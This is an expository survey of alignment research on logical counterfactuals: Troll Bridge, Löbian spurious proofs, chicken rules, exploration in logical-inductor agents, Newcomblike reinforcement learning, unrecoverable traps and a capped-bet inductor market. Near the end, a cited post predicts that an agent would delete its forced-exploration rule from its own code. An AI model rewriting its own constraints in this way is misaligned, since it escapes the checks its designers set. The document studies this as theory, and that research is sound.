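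PA has no proof that action 1 gives 10. In a nonstandard model where PA counts as inconsistent, the agent's search trivially succeeds, so the agent takes action 1 and gets 0. The conjecture therefore implies that if the agent took action 1, it would get 0 and PA would be inconsistent. Intuitively, the agent would get 10 and PA would still be consistent. Even someone who is unsure about that should be surprised by a theory that rules it out.

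Without a limit on proof length, the correct conditional has no proof to compare with the wrong one's, so Eisenstat limits the agent's search to proofs of length at most n. PA can then verify that the agent takes action 2, which makes it vacuously true that action 1 gives 10. The proof of this conditional must be longer than n, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1. The proof that action 1 gives 0 is only about log n long. So for large n, the wrong conditional has by far the shorter proof.

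Eisenstat blamed the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "the agent's search succeeded", which is valid but reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. In a causal model, an intervention cuts the links between the altered variable and its causes, so the change affects only what comes after it. For example, forcing a barometer to show a low reading does not make a storm more likely. Eisenstat argued that nobody yet had a good equivalent of this cutting for logic.

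Fallenstein noticed that the altered five-and-ten problem, in which the ten pays 0 if PA refutes taking it, is also a counterexample.

LaVictoire tried to rescue the idea in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, after discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell. The revised version assigns each counterfactual a number between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if its proof is much shorter than the proof of the opposite. It also adds the consistency of PA to the premises. In Eisenstat's example, the premises are now "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1". They contradict each other, but the proof that the agent gets 10 is very short, while the proof that it gets 0 needs Gödel's theorem. This approach is attractive because it fits how mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, since deriving a contradiction from that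 assumption takes a very long proof.

Eisenstat also found a counterexample to this version, but didn't consider it deep, since it is easy to write down statements that are hard to evaluate. A later post, *Counterfactual Induction*, builds proof length into a variant of logical induction, which required generalizing the notion of a probability distribution.

### An agent that can weigh risks

An agent that acts only on proofs cannot take a calculated risk, so Demski excuses its refusal to cross and criticizes only its reasoning. An agent with probabilities has no such excuse. Suppose that its probabilities respect logic, which means that it gives probability one to whatever PA proves and zero to whatever PA refutes. It also has an explicit chicken rule:

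```
A():
    if P(cross) = 0:   return cross
    if P(stay) = 0:    return stay
    return the action with the higher expected utility (stay if they tie)
```

The agent needs something like the chicken rule because an expectation conditional on an action is undefined if the action has probability zero. But the rule isn't a good reason to cross a bridge, and this troll blows up the bridge if and only if the agent crosses because of it.

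Let B again be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and suppose, inside PA, that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent gives B probability one, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying, and can't be crossing because of expected utility. (If PA is inconsistent, these expectations are meaningless, but PA then proves that the agent doesn't cross, so the first line still applies.) The agent must therefore be crossing because of the first line, so the troll blows up the bridge. PA thus proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

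As long as the agent gives probability zero only to sentences that PA refutes, the first line never actually applies, just as the original chicken rule never fires. So the agent compares −10 with 0 and stays.

The proof requires only that the explosion be worse than staying. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion were worse by only 0.000001. Since a safe crossing gains 10, crossing would then be worthwhile unless the probability of an explosion were above about 99.99999%, which is far higher than any plausible doubt about PA could justify.

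The agent can reach this conclusion without overestimating the chance that its logic is faulty. Suppose it assigns a probability of one in a billion to the first line applying. B implies that the agent crosses only in that case, so the probability that it crosses is also at most one in a billion. To evaluate crossing, the agent adds "I cross" to what it knows, which leaves only the one-in-a-billion case. A smaller initial probability would not help, because the conditional probability of an explosion would still be one.

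Demski considers this an outright mistake. The agent could judge the bridge probably safe, but instead it is certain of the worst outcome. If it crossed, it would get a payoff of 10.

The tie-breaking rule does not matter much. Demski handles an agent that crosses on ties by making the troll punish ties too, but the original troll is enough. Under the proof's assumption that B is provable, the agent compares −10 with 0, which is not a tie.

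A more natural objection is that no real agent knows everything that PA proves. Andrew Jacob Sauer argued that an agent with a reasonable way of handling uncertainty about logic would cross because the expected utility of crossing would be positive, which is a good reason. If it survived, it would also have some outside evidence of its own consistency. Demski replied that an uncertain agent still accepts proofs. Once it sees the Löbian proof, it becomes certain of B, and its earlier uncertainty no longer protects it.

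A sharper objection later in the discussion was that the argument fails on either reading of □. If □ means "provable in PA", B might be provable without the agent having found the proof. The agent might then cross because it still expected to gain, and □B → B would fail. If □ means "found by the agent's search", it covers only finitely many theorems, and Löb's theorem does not apply to a system that weak. Demski answered the second point by citing Critch's theorem about limited searches. That theorem has its own conditions, and Demski conceded that a limited search is not guaranteed to find the right proof. So an agent with little time to think may well cross, but it can't rely on continuing to cross as it gets better at finding proofs. Demski says that an agent built on a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time before it found the proof and stopped.

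### Is the agent making a mistake?

Gurkenglas, commenting on Demski's post, paraphrased the proof-based agent's reasoning and found it sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do. The bridge would then blow up, so the agent is better off not crossing.

The agent's belief is also true. PA proves that this agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent. One direction follows from B. For the other, if PA is inconsistent, it proves that crossing gives 10, so the agent crosses. Another commenter concluded that the agent reasons correctly about the kind of agent it is, and compared it with an agent that refuses to act unless it is certain that its logic is consistent. That agent never acts, because nobody can have that certainty, but its reasoning contains no error.

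A third commenter replied that an observer should make this inference but the agent should not. An observer who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. But the consistency of PA influences what the agent does, not the other way around. When deciding, the agent should consider only what its action would bring about. Demski agreed that this was the problem with the agent's reasoning.

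Some people accept that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. One commenter defended this view by arguing that everything else controls it too, because PA would be inconsistent if a ball were seen both to stop and to keep rolling, and an agent that can't prove PA consistent can't rule this out. Demski answered that this defence confuses two kinds of consistency. PA proves the negation of every contradiction, including the claim that the ball both stops and keeps rolling, so an agent using PA is certain that the world is consistent. But PA can't prove the arithmetical statement that no proof of a contradiction exists, and the troll's behaviour depends on that statement.

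Demski has also heard the claim about control from supporters of proof-based decision theory, who therefore consider the problem unfair. Demski accepts that the case against the proof-based agent depends almost entirely on whether the claim is unreasonable.

The dispute resembles an older one about the Smoking Lesion, a problem in which a lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who would enjoy smoking must decide whether to smoke. Evidential decision theory recommends the action with the highest conditional expectation. It seems to advise against smoking because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does not remove it. In Troll Bridge, logical inconsistency takes the place of the lesion. It would make the agent cross and the troll blow up the bridge, so the agent treats crossing as evidence of inconsistency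 and does not cross.

Proof-based agents behave like evidential ones here because both treat an action as if it were an observation, adding it to what they know and seeing what follows. Demski is generally unsatisfied with how the original smoking lesion problem is set up, and has come to think of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion". Troll Bridge is worse for the agent because crossing is evidence of inconsistency only if the agent accepts the proof that says so, whereas the lesion causes cancer whatever anyone believes about smoking. An agent that ignored the proof would cross for ordinary reasons, and its crossing would not be evidence of inconsistency.

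Demski tried to isolate this circularity with an example from chess. A player sees a way to force checkmate in four moves by putting the queen in danger. But usually only poor players put their queen in danger, and a poor player would bungle the rest. The player concludes that the move would fail and doesn't make it. Demski objects that one should judge a move by its consequences before deciding whether it is a poor player's move.

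Gurkenglas did not accept that this was always wrong. A player whose skill varies from day to day should rely less on it after making a few bad moves. Such a player could reasonably anticipate this and be careful with moves that look especially good to someone playing badly. Demski conceded the point and agreed that the agent's reasoning would make sense if Troll Bridge were really analogous. But Demski still rejected a narrower pattern, in which the player has no independent reason to think a move is bad. The move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and they would follow only because making this move is a sign of playing badly.

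By the end of the exchange, Demski was willing to consider that the proof-based agent might be on the sane side of this line. That agent acts only on proofs and can never know that crossing is safe, so it has some outside reason to think that it would cross only if something had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent is free to cross as a gamble, and nothing but the Löbian proof suggests that it would cross only by mistake. Its whole case against crossing is therefore a proof that works only because the agent would act on it. This seems to be the right place to draw the line, and it means that most of the case against the chicken rule rests on the probabilistic version.

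### Which trolls are fair

Trolls that defeat a given agent are easy to invent, and most are of little interest. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski proposed two tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem. The agent must fail regardless of its initial beliefs, and there must still be a sense that it could have succeeded by acting differently.

Demski gives an example of a troll that fails the test about starting beliefs. It blows up the bridge whenever a reinforcement learner, an agent that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning, crosses as an experiment. An agent that starts out pessimistic about the bridge never learns that crossing can be safe, while an optimistic one crosses because it expects a reward, gets one, and keeps crossing. The pessimistic agent is unlucky, but its reasoning isn't crazy.

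A harsher version of this troll also punishes any crossing that is not backed by a record of successful crossings. Every learner then fails, regardless of its starting beliefs. But no agent could ever make the first successful crossing needed to begin such a record, so a learner that is punished every time it tries to cross is right to stop trying.

Eisenstat's problem passes both tests. The probabilistic agent does not cross, however confident it initially is in PA, even though the bridge would hold if it crossed in pursuit of the higher payoff. The proof-based version has the further advantage that the troll's condition does not mention the agent's reasoning. The payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent, so every program that crosses gets 10, whereas in the altered five-and-ten problem the payoff depended on what PA proved about the agent.

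The troll has to match the agent's logic. If the agent reasons in PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent, it easily proves that crossing gives 10, and it crosses. To stop it, the troll has to blow up the bridge when this stronger system is inconsistent, and the original argument applies again.

How "dumb" is defined can also make the problem unfair. One reader suggested a troll that punishes crossing whenever the agent's own logic proves that crossing is bad. Demski objected that this assumes proofs are the right way to judge actions, which is the point in dispute. A fair troll punishes only what supporters of the decision theory being tested would call a bad reason. Supporters of proof-based decision theory would presumably agree that a proof from an inconsistent system is a bad reason. They would probably say the same of a chicken rule that they included only on the assumption that it would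 never fire.

Demski sees problems like this mainly as a way to find out what a theory of counterfactuals implies, and does not claim that they are common. Spurious proofs are a much more common danger, so removing the chicken rule to get the agent across the bridge would be a bad trade. Before removing it, a designer would need another way to block spurious proofs, and some alternatives face their own versions of the Troll Bridge problem. Eisenstat took the problem as an argument for causal decision theory in a broad sense, in which an agent's counterfactual expectations need not follow from what it can prove. A less radical idea is to make the agent occasionally cross the bridge regardless of what it has proved, so that it can see that the bridge holds.

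## Exploration: taking each action now and then

An agent can misjudge an action without proving anything false or silly about it, simply because it never takes the action and so never sees what it pays. Garrabrant showed this in 2017, in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, with an agent that faces the five-and-ten problem over and over and relies on a logical inductor instead of a proof search. In round n it does this:

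```
A_n:
    if E_n(U | A_n = 5) > E_n(U | A_n = 10):   return 5
    return 10
```

E_n(U | A_n = 5) is the agent's expected utility conditional on taking the five, calculated from the inductor's prices on day n. Utility is a tenth of the bill's value, so the five gives 0.5 and the ten gives 1. Garrabrant described a logical inductor that keeps the agent taking the five forever, even though the ten is worth more.

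One trader in this inductor's market starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional contracts, which are bets that are refunded unless a stated condition holds. These contracts hold the expectation for the five at about 0.5 and the expectation for the ten at about 0, so the agent takes the five. The bets about the five turn out to be accurate, and the bets about the ten are refunded. The trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. No other trader has enough money to move the prices much, and none can profit by correcting the price for the ten, because the agent never takes it.

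Asking the traders about each action separately doesn't obviously help. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen described a scheme in which every trader receives a possible action as input and forecasts its consequences. But the market can score only the forecasts for the action the agent took, and Benson-Tilsen expected the scheme to suffer from spurious counterfactuals.

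The five-and-ten problem is a slightly unfortunate example, because PA can prove what taking the ten pays. *Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) argues that this makes Garrabrant's construction fail for the standard logical inductor, since once the proof appears, even a small trader can bet enough on it to outweigh the rich trader. One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested treating the example as an illustration of problems where the agent lacks the computing power to prove the payoffs and must generalize from experience.

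### Making the bad bets count

Garrabrant's remedy is to have the agent take each action occasionally, whatever it expects. Two lines at the top of the code do this, where P_n is the inductor's probability on day n and ε is a small number such as 0.01:

```
    if P_n(A_n = 5) < ε:    return 5
    if P_n(A_n = 10) < ε:   return 10
```

The agent doesn't need a coin, because it can use its predictions about itself as a source of randomness. If the inductor kept giving the ten a probability below 1%, the agent would take the ten every time, and a trader who bet on the ten would get rich. If the probability stayed well above 1% while the agent kept taking the five, a trader who bet against the ten would get rich. So the probability stays around 1%, and the agent takes the ten in roughly 1% of rounds, which the inductor can't predict in advance. Garrabrant's talk *What would I do* (2020) uses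 the same trick to build a general source of randomness from a program that predicts its own output and then does the opposite.

A made-up example shows how exploration ruins the rich trader. Suppose it has $400, and in each round other traders will buy 100 contracts that pay $1 each if the agent takes the ten and gets a utility of 1. The contracts are void if the agent takes the five. To keep the agent on the five, the rich trader must hold the price below $0.50, so it sells all 100 for less than $50. In about 99 rounds out of 100, the agent takes the five and the trader loses nothing. But whenever the agent explores, the trader pays out $100 and loses more than $50. Its money runs out within eight explorations, or about 800 rounds. The price then rises towards $1, and the agent switches to the ten except when it explores. The agent's average utility rises from 0.505 to 0.995. Without exploration,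 the trader would still have its $400 and the agent would get 0.5 in every round.

A reader of Garrabrant's post suggested that the market need only believe each action has some chance of happening, but another reader answered that this would not be enough. The contracts are void unless the agent actually takes the ten, so the rich trader loses no money if the market merely believes the agent might take it.

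### From the chicken rule to exploration

That exchange marks the main difference between exploration and the chicken rule, which works without ever firing. Demski nevertheless regards them as close relatives, and *Troll Bridge* connects them by a series of small changes:

- The agent takes an action if PA proves that it will not.
- The agent takes an action if it gives the action probability zero.
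- The agent takes an action if it gives the action a probability below ε.
- The agent takes an action at random with probability ε.

The top two rules are equivalent for an agent that assigns probability zero to exactly the sentences that PA refutes. They guarantee only that, for each action, there is a logical model in which the agent takes it. The threshold rule and the random rule also give the agent actual experience of every action. They differ only in their source of randomness, which is the agent's own probabilities for the threshold rule and something outside the agent for the random rule.

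Actions that are merely unlikely also pose a numerical problem. *Musings on Exploration* (2018) stresses that dividing by a small probability magnifies any error in a conditional expectation. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 if the action has a probability of 1%, and 10 if the probability is 0.01%.

Exploring at a fixed rate means making the same small sacrifice forever, so a designer would like the rate to fall. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), which sets out an idea of Garrabrant's, explains why lowering the rate takes care. If the agent explores with probability 1/2ⁿ in round n, it is expected to explore only once in total, and a rich trader will survive that. A rate of 1/n also falls to zero, but the expected total keeps growing, to about 7 explorations in the first thousand rounds and 14 in the first million. Even a rate of 1/n is not enough if the trader interferes only in rounds 2,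 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the expected total over those rounds is again one.

The solution is to give a positive weight to every set of rounds that an efficient program can pick out, with the weights adding up to one. The agent then explores in the kth round of each set with a probability of at least the set's weight divided by k. Each set gets an unlimited amount of exploration, while the overall rate still falls to zero. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* (2018) found that the obvious proof of this fails if the market learns too late whether the agent explored, though an update added that a suitable limit on the delay is enough to avoid the problem.

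Simply shrinking ε in the threshold rule does not work. Garrabrant pointed out that traders could hold the probability of an action just above the threshold on a sparse set of days. The agent would never explore on those days, and the traders would lose only a limited amount because the threshold is tiny then.

The same idea applies to hypotheses as well as actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) requires an agent to test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often.

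### A troll that punishes exploration

Exploration looks like an obvious answer to Troll Bridge. Suppose the agent sometimes crosses on the toss of a coin, and the troll still blows up the bridge only when the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. The Löbian proof depended on showing that an agent which had proved crossing to be bad could cross for no other reason. The coin is another reason, so that step fails, and the agent also gets to see the bridge hold. (It must not be able to work out the coin's result beforehand. In any round where PA proves that the agent isn't exploring, the step is valid again.)

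Demski did not accept this as a solution, because the troll is supposed to punish crossing for any reason other than that crossing is a good idea, and a coin toss is such a reason. So the troll for this agent blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring, as well as if it crosses because of the chicken rule. The agent faces the bridge repeatedly, and its probabilities respect logic:

```
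A():
    with a small probability:   toss a coin to choose cross or stay
    if P(cross) = 0:   return cross
    if P(stay) = 0:    return stay
    return the action with the higher expected utility
           (choose at random if they tie)
```

The Löbian proof needs only one change. Let B be "if the agent crosses in this round, it gets −10", and suppose, inside PA, that B is provable and that the agent crosses. As before, it cannot be crossing to maximize expected utility, so it is either exploring or following the chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge in both cases. PA therefore proves that if B is provable, B is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

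From then on the agent crosses only when it explores, and each time the bridge blows up. Exploration was meant to produce evidence against bad proofs, but here all the new evidence supports one. Earlier evidence doesn't help either, because an agent that respects logic trusts a proof over even a long record of safe crossings.

A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning can still cross if it starts out optimistic. Suppose it explores in 2% of rounds and crosses in half of those. An optimistic learner crosses deliberately in the other 98%, getting 10 each time, and gets −10 for each exploratory crossing. That averages about 9.8 per crossing, so it keeps crossing. A pessimistic learner crosses only while exploring and gets −10 every time. The logical agent stops crossing however optimistic it was at the start.

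*Musings on Exploration* defends the exploring agent by arguing that this troll is unfair to almost everyone. It considers the standard strategies for multi-armed bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. Some strategies randomize, some deliberately overrate options they have rarely tried, and some add a bonus for the information an option would provide. A troll can detect and punish any of these. The one apparent exception was Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and acts as if it were true. But the post's author conceded in the comments that a troll could catch a version of this too, by punishing any crossing that was not the agent's top-ranked action. Such trolls make randomized trials useless, even though these trials are one of the best ways to find out what causes what.

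This is a good defence of the pessimistic learner, which has only misleading data. It is less convincing for the agent that respects logic, which may have plenty of good data from deliberate crossings but discards them because of a proof that holds only because the agent acts on it.

### Surprise actions and expected ones

Exploration also has a problem in situations more ordinary than the troll bridge, where people or programs predict what the agent will do. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly, which can differ from what happens when everyone knows it will take that action.

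Garrabrant's example is a variant of the five-and-ten problem that works like Newcomb's problem. Up to a scaling factor, the agent gets the bill it takes plus $100 times the probability its own inductor gave to its taking the five. Suppose it explores 1% of the time and otherwise takes the five. It normally gets 5 + 99 = $104, but when it explores the ten, the prediction is the same and it gets 10 + 99 = $109. The ten looks $5 better, so the agent switches. The inductor soon learns this and lowers the probability of the five to 1%, so the agent gets only 10 + 1 = $11. Exploring the five now pays $6, so the agent never switches back.

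The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against a similarly powerful opponent that tries to imitate the agent. The opponent can't foresee a random defection, so the agent gets a better result when it defects this way, and it learns to defect. The opponent then learns to expect defection, but the agent sees no connection between this and its own choices. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* (2017) described the chicken rule and exploration as systematically cutting the links between the agent and whatever predicts it. Some of those links are useful, such as the one that lets a partner predict the agent's cooperation.

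*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. It proves that if such a learner's estimates become accurate for all its actions, the learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are all the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, always taking one box earns 10 on average and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both.

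Exploration makes this result strict. If the estimates had to be accurate only for actions that the learner keeps taking, always taking one box would also pass the test, because the learner would never find out about the extra 5. So the learner can stay with this better policy only if it stops exploring.

Bell and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars. If a car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, the experiment would probably favor careful driving, since other drivers wouldn't know which kind of day it was. Once they learn that these cars are always careful, they may start cutting them off. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the result as a reason to evaluate whole policies more directly, instead of only learning the values of actions.

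*Predictable Exploration* considers an obvious fix, exploring at times that others can foresee. In Newcomb's problem, the agent would then learn that predictably taking one box pays well. The post describes two problems with this. If the agent's own inductor can also foresee the exploration, the agent knows what it is about to do, and its expectations for the other actions become unreliable again. And in a prisoner's dilemma, predictable cooperation gives the other player a reason to defect, so the agent would learn to defect.

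The post suggests handling the prisoner's dilemma by exploring rules of behaviour instead of single actions. One such rule, NicerBot, is to cooperate with a probability slightly higher than the other player's estimated probability of cooperating. The other player does best by cooperating if they can see that the agent follows this rule, so the agent would learn that the rule works well. The post concedes that some agents based on logical inductors would defect anyway, and that a shrewd opponent would hold out for a more generous rule.

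To address the other difficulty, the post suggests letting the market make the decision, including any exploration, after running for less time than usual. This early market cannot predict its own exploration, but other agents with more computing time can. Its decision is also less intelligent because it has had less time to run. The agent could reduce this loss by using the early market only to choose a policy for responding to its later beliefs. The early market would still have to be sensible enough to choose well, and according to the post, it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

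### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

All these schemes assume that the agent survives its experiments. If one available action would destroy the world, and the agent explores it with probability 1 in 1,000 per decision, it has a 63% chance of having taken that action after 1,000 decisions and an over 99% chance after 5,000. Lowering the rate over time doesn't solve this, because the expected number of exploratory actions must still be infinite for exploration to work.

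Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about agents that, in any computable environment, eventually do as well as is still possible from their current situation. Unless the true environment offers nearly maximal rewards forever, every event either happens to such an agent or becomes permanently out of its reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it could not destroy itself if it tried.

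The proof relies on such an agent never permanently giving up on any course of action. Suppose it gave up on one after ten attempts. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the highest possible reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The agent has to try again to do well in that environment too, so it keeps trying everything, including actions that have a real chance of destroying it.

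Cohen and colleagues contrast this with an agent that explores only when it expects the information to make up for the reward it gives up. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after that, with an even chance that the date never comes. Future rewards count for 10% less with each step. At the start, trying the risky action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should experiment. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date never comes rises to at least 102/103. The expected value of another attempt is then less than 0.46, which is below the safe action's 0.5, so the agent sensibly gives up.

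Demski also prefers this kind of exploration in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, but expects that a proof that it leads to successful learning would need several assumptions. The agent must believe, confidently and correctly, that no action is an inescapable trap, or at least its belief in traps must be the only thing that stops it from exploring. It must get enough feedback about its utility. And it probably must not face problems like Newcomb's, because experiments can't determine an action's utility when that utility depends on whether the agent was going to take the action.

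An agent that explores only for information can also be too afraid of traps to learn. If it starts out convinced that every series of actions except one leads to hell, it will follow that one forever. *Musings on Exploration* suggests that an agent could begin by deferring to a human when it suspects a trap, and that other evidence would usually reveal later which traps are imaginary. For example, people can tell that launching a full nuclear arsenal is dangerous without trying it. One commenter was less optimistic, because some simple hypotheses predict well until a critical moment and then fail, so no earlier evidence could rule them out. Cohen and colleagues' agent also explores by letting a mentor choose. It eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, but somebody has to find a mentor who can be trusted not to cause the disaster.

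*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that an agent with forced exploration would delete the exploration rule from its own code, because it would believe it could do better without the rule. A commenter replied that an agent would keep the rule if it could recognise that it needed the rule to judge actions it hadn't taken. This is possible, but only if the agent doubts its current estimates, and an agent that trusts its proofs can't doubt what it has proved. For the same reason, exploring for information doesn't protect against spurious proofs. An agent that respects logic and has proved that the ten pays nothing expects to learn nothing by taking it. Forced exploration would at least make the agent take the ten and see what it pays.

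## Capping the bets inside a logical inductor

The Löbian argument about the troll's bridge depends on the agent believing whatever it proves. An agent built on a logical inductor takes its beliefs from market prices, so the argument works against it only if a new proof moves the prices far enough. In the standard design, a proof seems to outweigh all opposing bets, and the agent stays off the bridge. *Passing Troll Bridge*, which a researcher writing as Diffractor posted in February 2018, changes one rule of the market so that opposing bets can still affect the prices.

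### How the market sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues build their inductor from three programs. One keeps each trader within a budget, one merges all the traders into a single firm, and one sets the day's prices.

A trader's orders may depend on the prices, but only smoothly, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden change in the order. Otherwise there might be no workable price. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents, a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so there would be no price at which it didn't trade. If the trader's orders have to change smoothly, there must be some price between buying and selling at which it abstains.

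The budget rule applies in every plausible world, meaning any way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published so far. In each of these worlds, a trader with a budget of b dollars can lose no more on today's trade than b plus the value of its earlier trades. The program scales down any trade that would break this rule.

The firm includes copies of every efficient trader, with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It gives the copy of the kth trader with budget b a weight of 1/2^(k+b). Across all its copies, the first trader on the list can lose at most $1, the second 50 cents and the third 25 cents, so the whole list can lose at most $2. A trader's place on the list therefore sets its effective initial wealth.

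The third program then looks for prices at which the firm as a whole can gain no more than 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true. To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues consider raising the price of anything the firm would buy and lowering the price of anything it would sell. A standard theorem about continuous functions guarantees that some set of prices is left unchanged by this adjustment. At those prices, the firm buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The program searches for prices close enough to these to keep any gain within the limit.

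The firm gains less than $1 over all days, which is why no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. The other traders can lose at most $2 between them, so if one trader's profits were unlimited, the firm's would be too.

### What a proof does to a price

Suppose the deductive process publishes a sentence that has been trading at 50 cents. The sentence is now true in every plausible world, so a trader that buys it can't lose. The budget rule limits only losses, so it doesn't limit this purchase. The trader can order as many shares as it can specify, and Diffractor notes that this maximum grows double-exponentially with the day.

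The twentieth trader on the list has a weight of about one millionth and can never lose more than a tiny fraction of a cent. But it can order a trillion shares of the proved sentence, or about a million after weighting. The whole market never holds as much as $3 (the traders' $2 plus the firm's total gain of less than $1), so the trader can't make $3 on those million shares, which means their price must be above $0.99999. Even a much richer trader couldn't keep the price at 50 cents, because it would have to take the other side of a million bets and lose 50 cents on each.

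Diffractor considered this an unexpected loophole. It lets a proof of an outcome bring that outcome about, which is what a Löbian argument needs, so spurious proofs might again affect decisions based on a logical inductor. Diffractor also strongly suspected that the order in which the deductive process publishes its theorems could make any given inductor settle on either the five dollars or the ten.

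### The Löbian argument for a market

In the version of Troll Bridge that Diffractor uses, the agent gets 0.5 for staying off the bridge and 1 for crossing, but if it crosses while exploring, the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Each day the agent uses the prices to calculate the expected utilities of crossing and staying, then takes the action with the higher expected utility unless it is exploring.

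Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) sketches why such an agent should end up refusing to cross, and credits the ideas mainly to Eisenstat. Its payoffs are ten times larger than in the version below, and its agent uses an early state of the market to decide how to use a later one, which the version below leaves out. Let Bₙ be "if the agent crosses on day n, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that the deductive process has published Bₙ by day n, and that the agent crosses on day n.
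2. Either the agent is exploring, or it expects more from crossing than from staying.
3. If n is large enough, the market has adjusted to the published theorem. The agent then expects about 0 from crossing and about 0.5 from staying.
4. So the agent must be exploring. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets 0.
5. So for every large enough n, if the deductive process has published Bₙ by day n, then Bₙ is true.
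6. By Löb's theorem, Bₙ is true for every large enough n.

Once the deductive process publishes this result, the agent crosses only when it explores.

In the third step, the price of Bₙ has to come very close to $1 before it determines the agent's choice. Bₙ is true whenever the agent stays, so its price may be high simply because the agent rarely crosses. Suppose the agent has a 1% probability of crossing. If Bₙ costs 99 cents, the remaining 1% could consist entirely of safe crossings, and the agent could still expect a utility of 1 from crossing. If Bₙ costs 99.9 cents, the probability of a safe crossing is at most 0.1%, so the agent expects a utility of at most 0.1 from crossing. Unlimited bets on a proved sentence bring its price close enough to $1.

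This is how an agent could stop crossing after many safe crossings, as Demski claimed in *Troll Bridge*. Each deliberate crossing refutes Bₙ for that day, but the argument covers only days after some threshold, so a long safe record doesn't contradict it. *Troll Bridge* omits the proof, and Demski had not checked the 2017 sketch in detail.

### A trader with 90% of the wealth

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, doubted the argument in a comment on Demski's sketch. He said he hadn't thought about it very carefully, but warned that one has to be "super careful" about the words "sufficiently large" and about Löb's theorem. He suggested imagining that a trader with 90% of the initial wealth really wants the agent to cross, and asking what happens when it tries.

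In reply, Demski first considered a variant of logical induction in which a sentence's price jumps to $1 as soon as the deductive process publishes it. In that variant, a proof that crossing is bad would immediately eliminate the wealthy trader, however much money it had. Demski expected a similar result when prices merely rise quickly after a proof. But he could see how the difference might block the argument, and agreed that it needed a more thorough check.

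Diffractor checked this for both designs. The variant with jumping prices "probably" converges to refusing the bridge, and the loophole "appears to allow" the same failure in the standard inductor. In the standard market, then, having 90% or even 99.9% of the wealth does not help, because that is still a finite amount and a trader with a proof can place a bet large enough to make it negligible. But Christiano's question suggests fixing this by making wealth count even against a trader with a proof.

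### Limiting shares instead of losses

Diffractor's modified market changes one quantity in the budget rule. In every plausible world, the two rules require:

```
standard:  loss on today's trade     <=  b + value of earlier trades
capped:    shares in today's trade   <=  b + value of earlier trades
```

A share is never worth more than $1, so a trader can lose at most $1 per share traded. The capped rule is therefore at least as strict as the standard one, and it is much stricter for bets that seem certain to win. A trader with a proof can still bet on it, but only in proportion to its wealth.

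Suppose a trader with $1,000, which Diffractor calls the enforcer, favours crossing. It trades contracts that pay $1 if the agent crosses and gets 1, pay nothing if the agent crosses and gets 0, and are void if the agent stays. Their price is the agent's expected utility for crossing. The enforcer buys whenever the price is below 51 cents, and buys more as the price falls, until it reaches its limit at 50.5 cents. Another trader has only $10, but it has a published proof of Bₙ and so tries to sell these contracts.

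Under the standard rule, the seller can't lose in any plausible world, because each contract either pays nothing or is void. It offers a million of them. The enforcer could lose the full price of every contract it buys, and the rule caps its losses at $1,000, so it can buy them all only if each costs at most a tenth of a cent. The agent then expects 0.5 from staying and at most 0.001 from crossing, so it stays, which makes Bₙ true.

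Under the capped rule, the seller can offer only 10 contracts. The enforcer can buy up to 1,000 (counting each contract as one share), so buying all 10 uses 1% of its limit. If its purchases increase linearly as the price falls from 51 to 50.5 cents, the price falls by 1% of that distance, to 50.995 cents. The agent expects 0.50995 from crossing and 0.5 from staying, so it crosses despite the proof. If the agent isn't exploring, the bridge holds and it gets 1.

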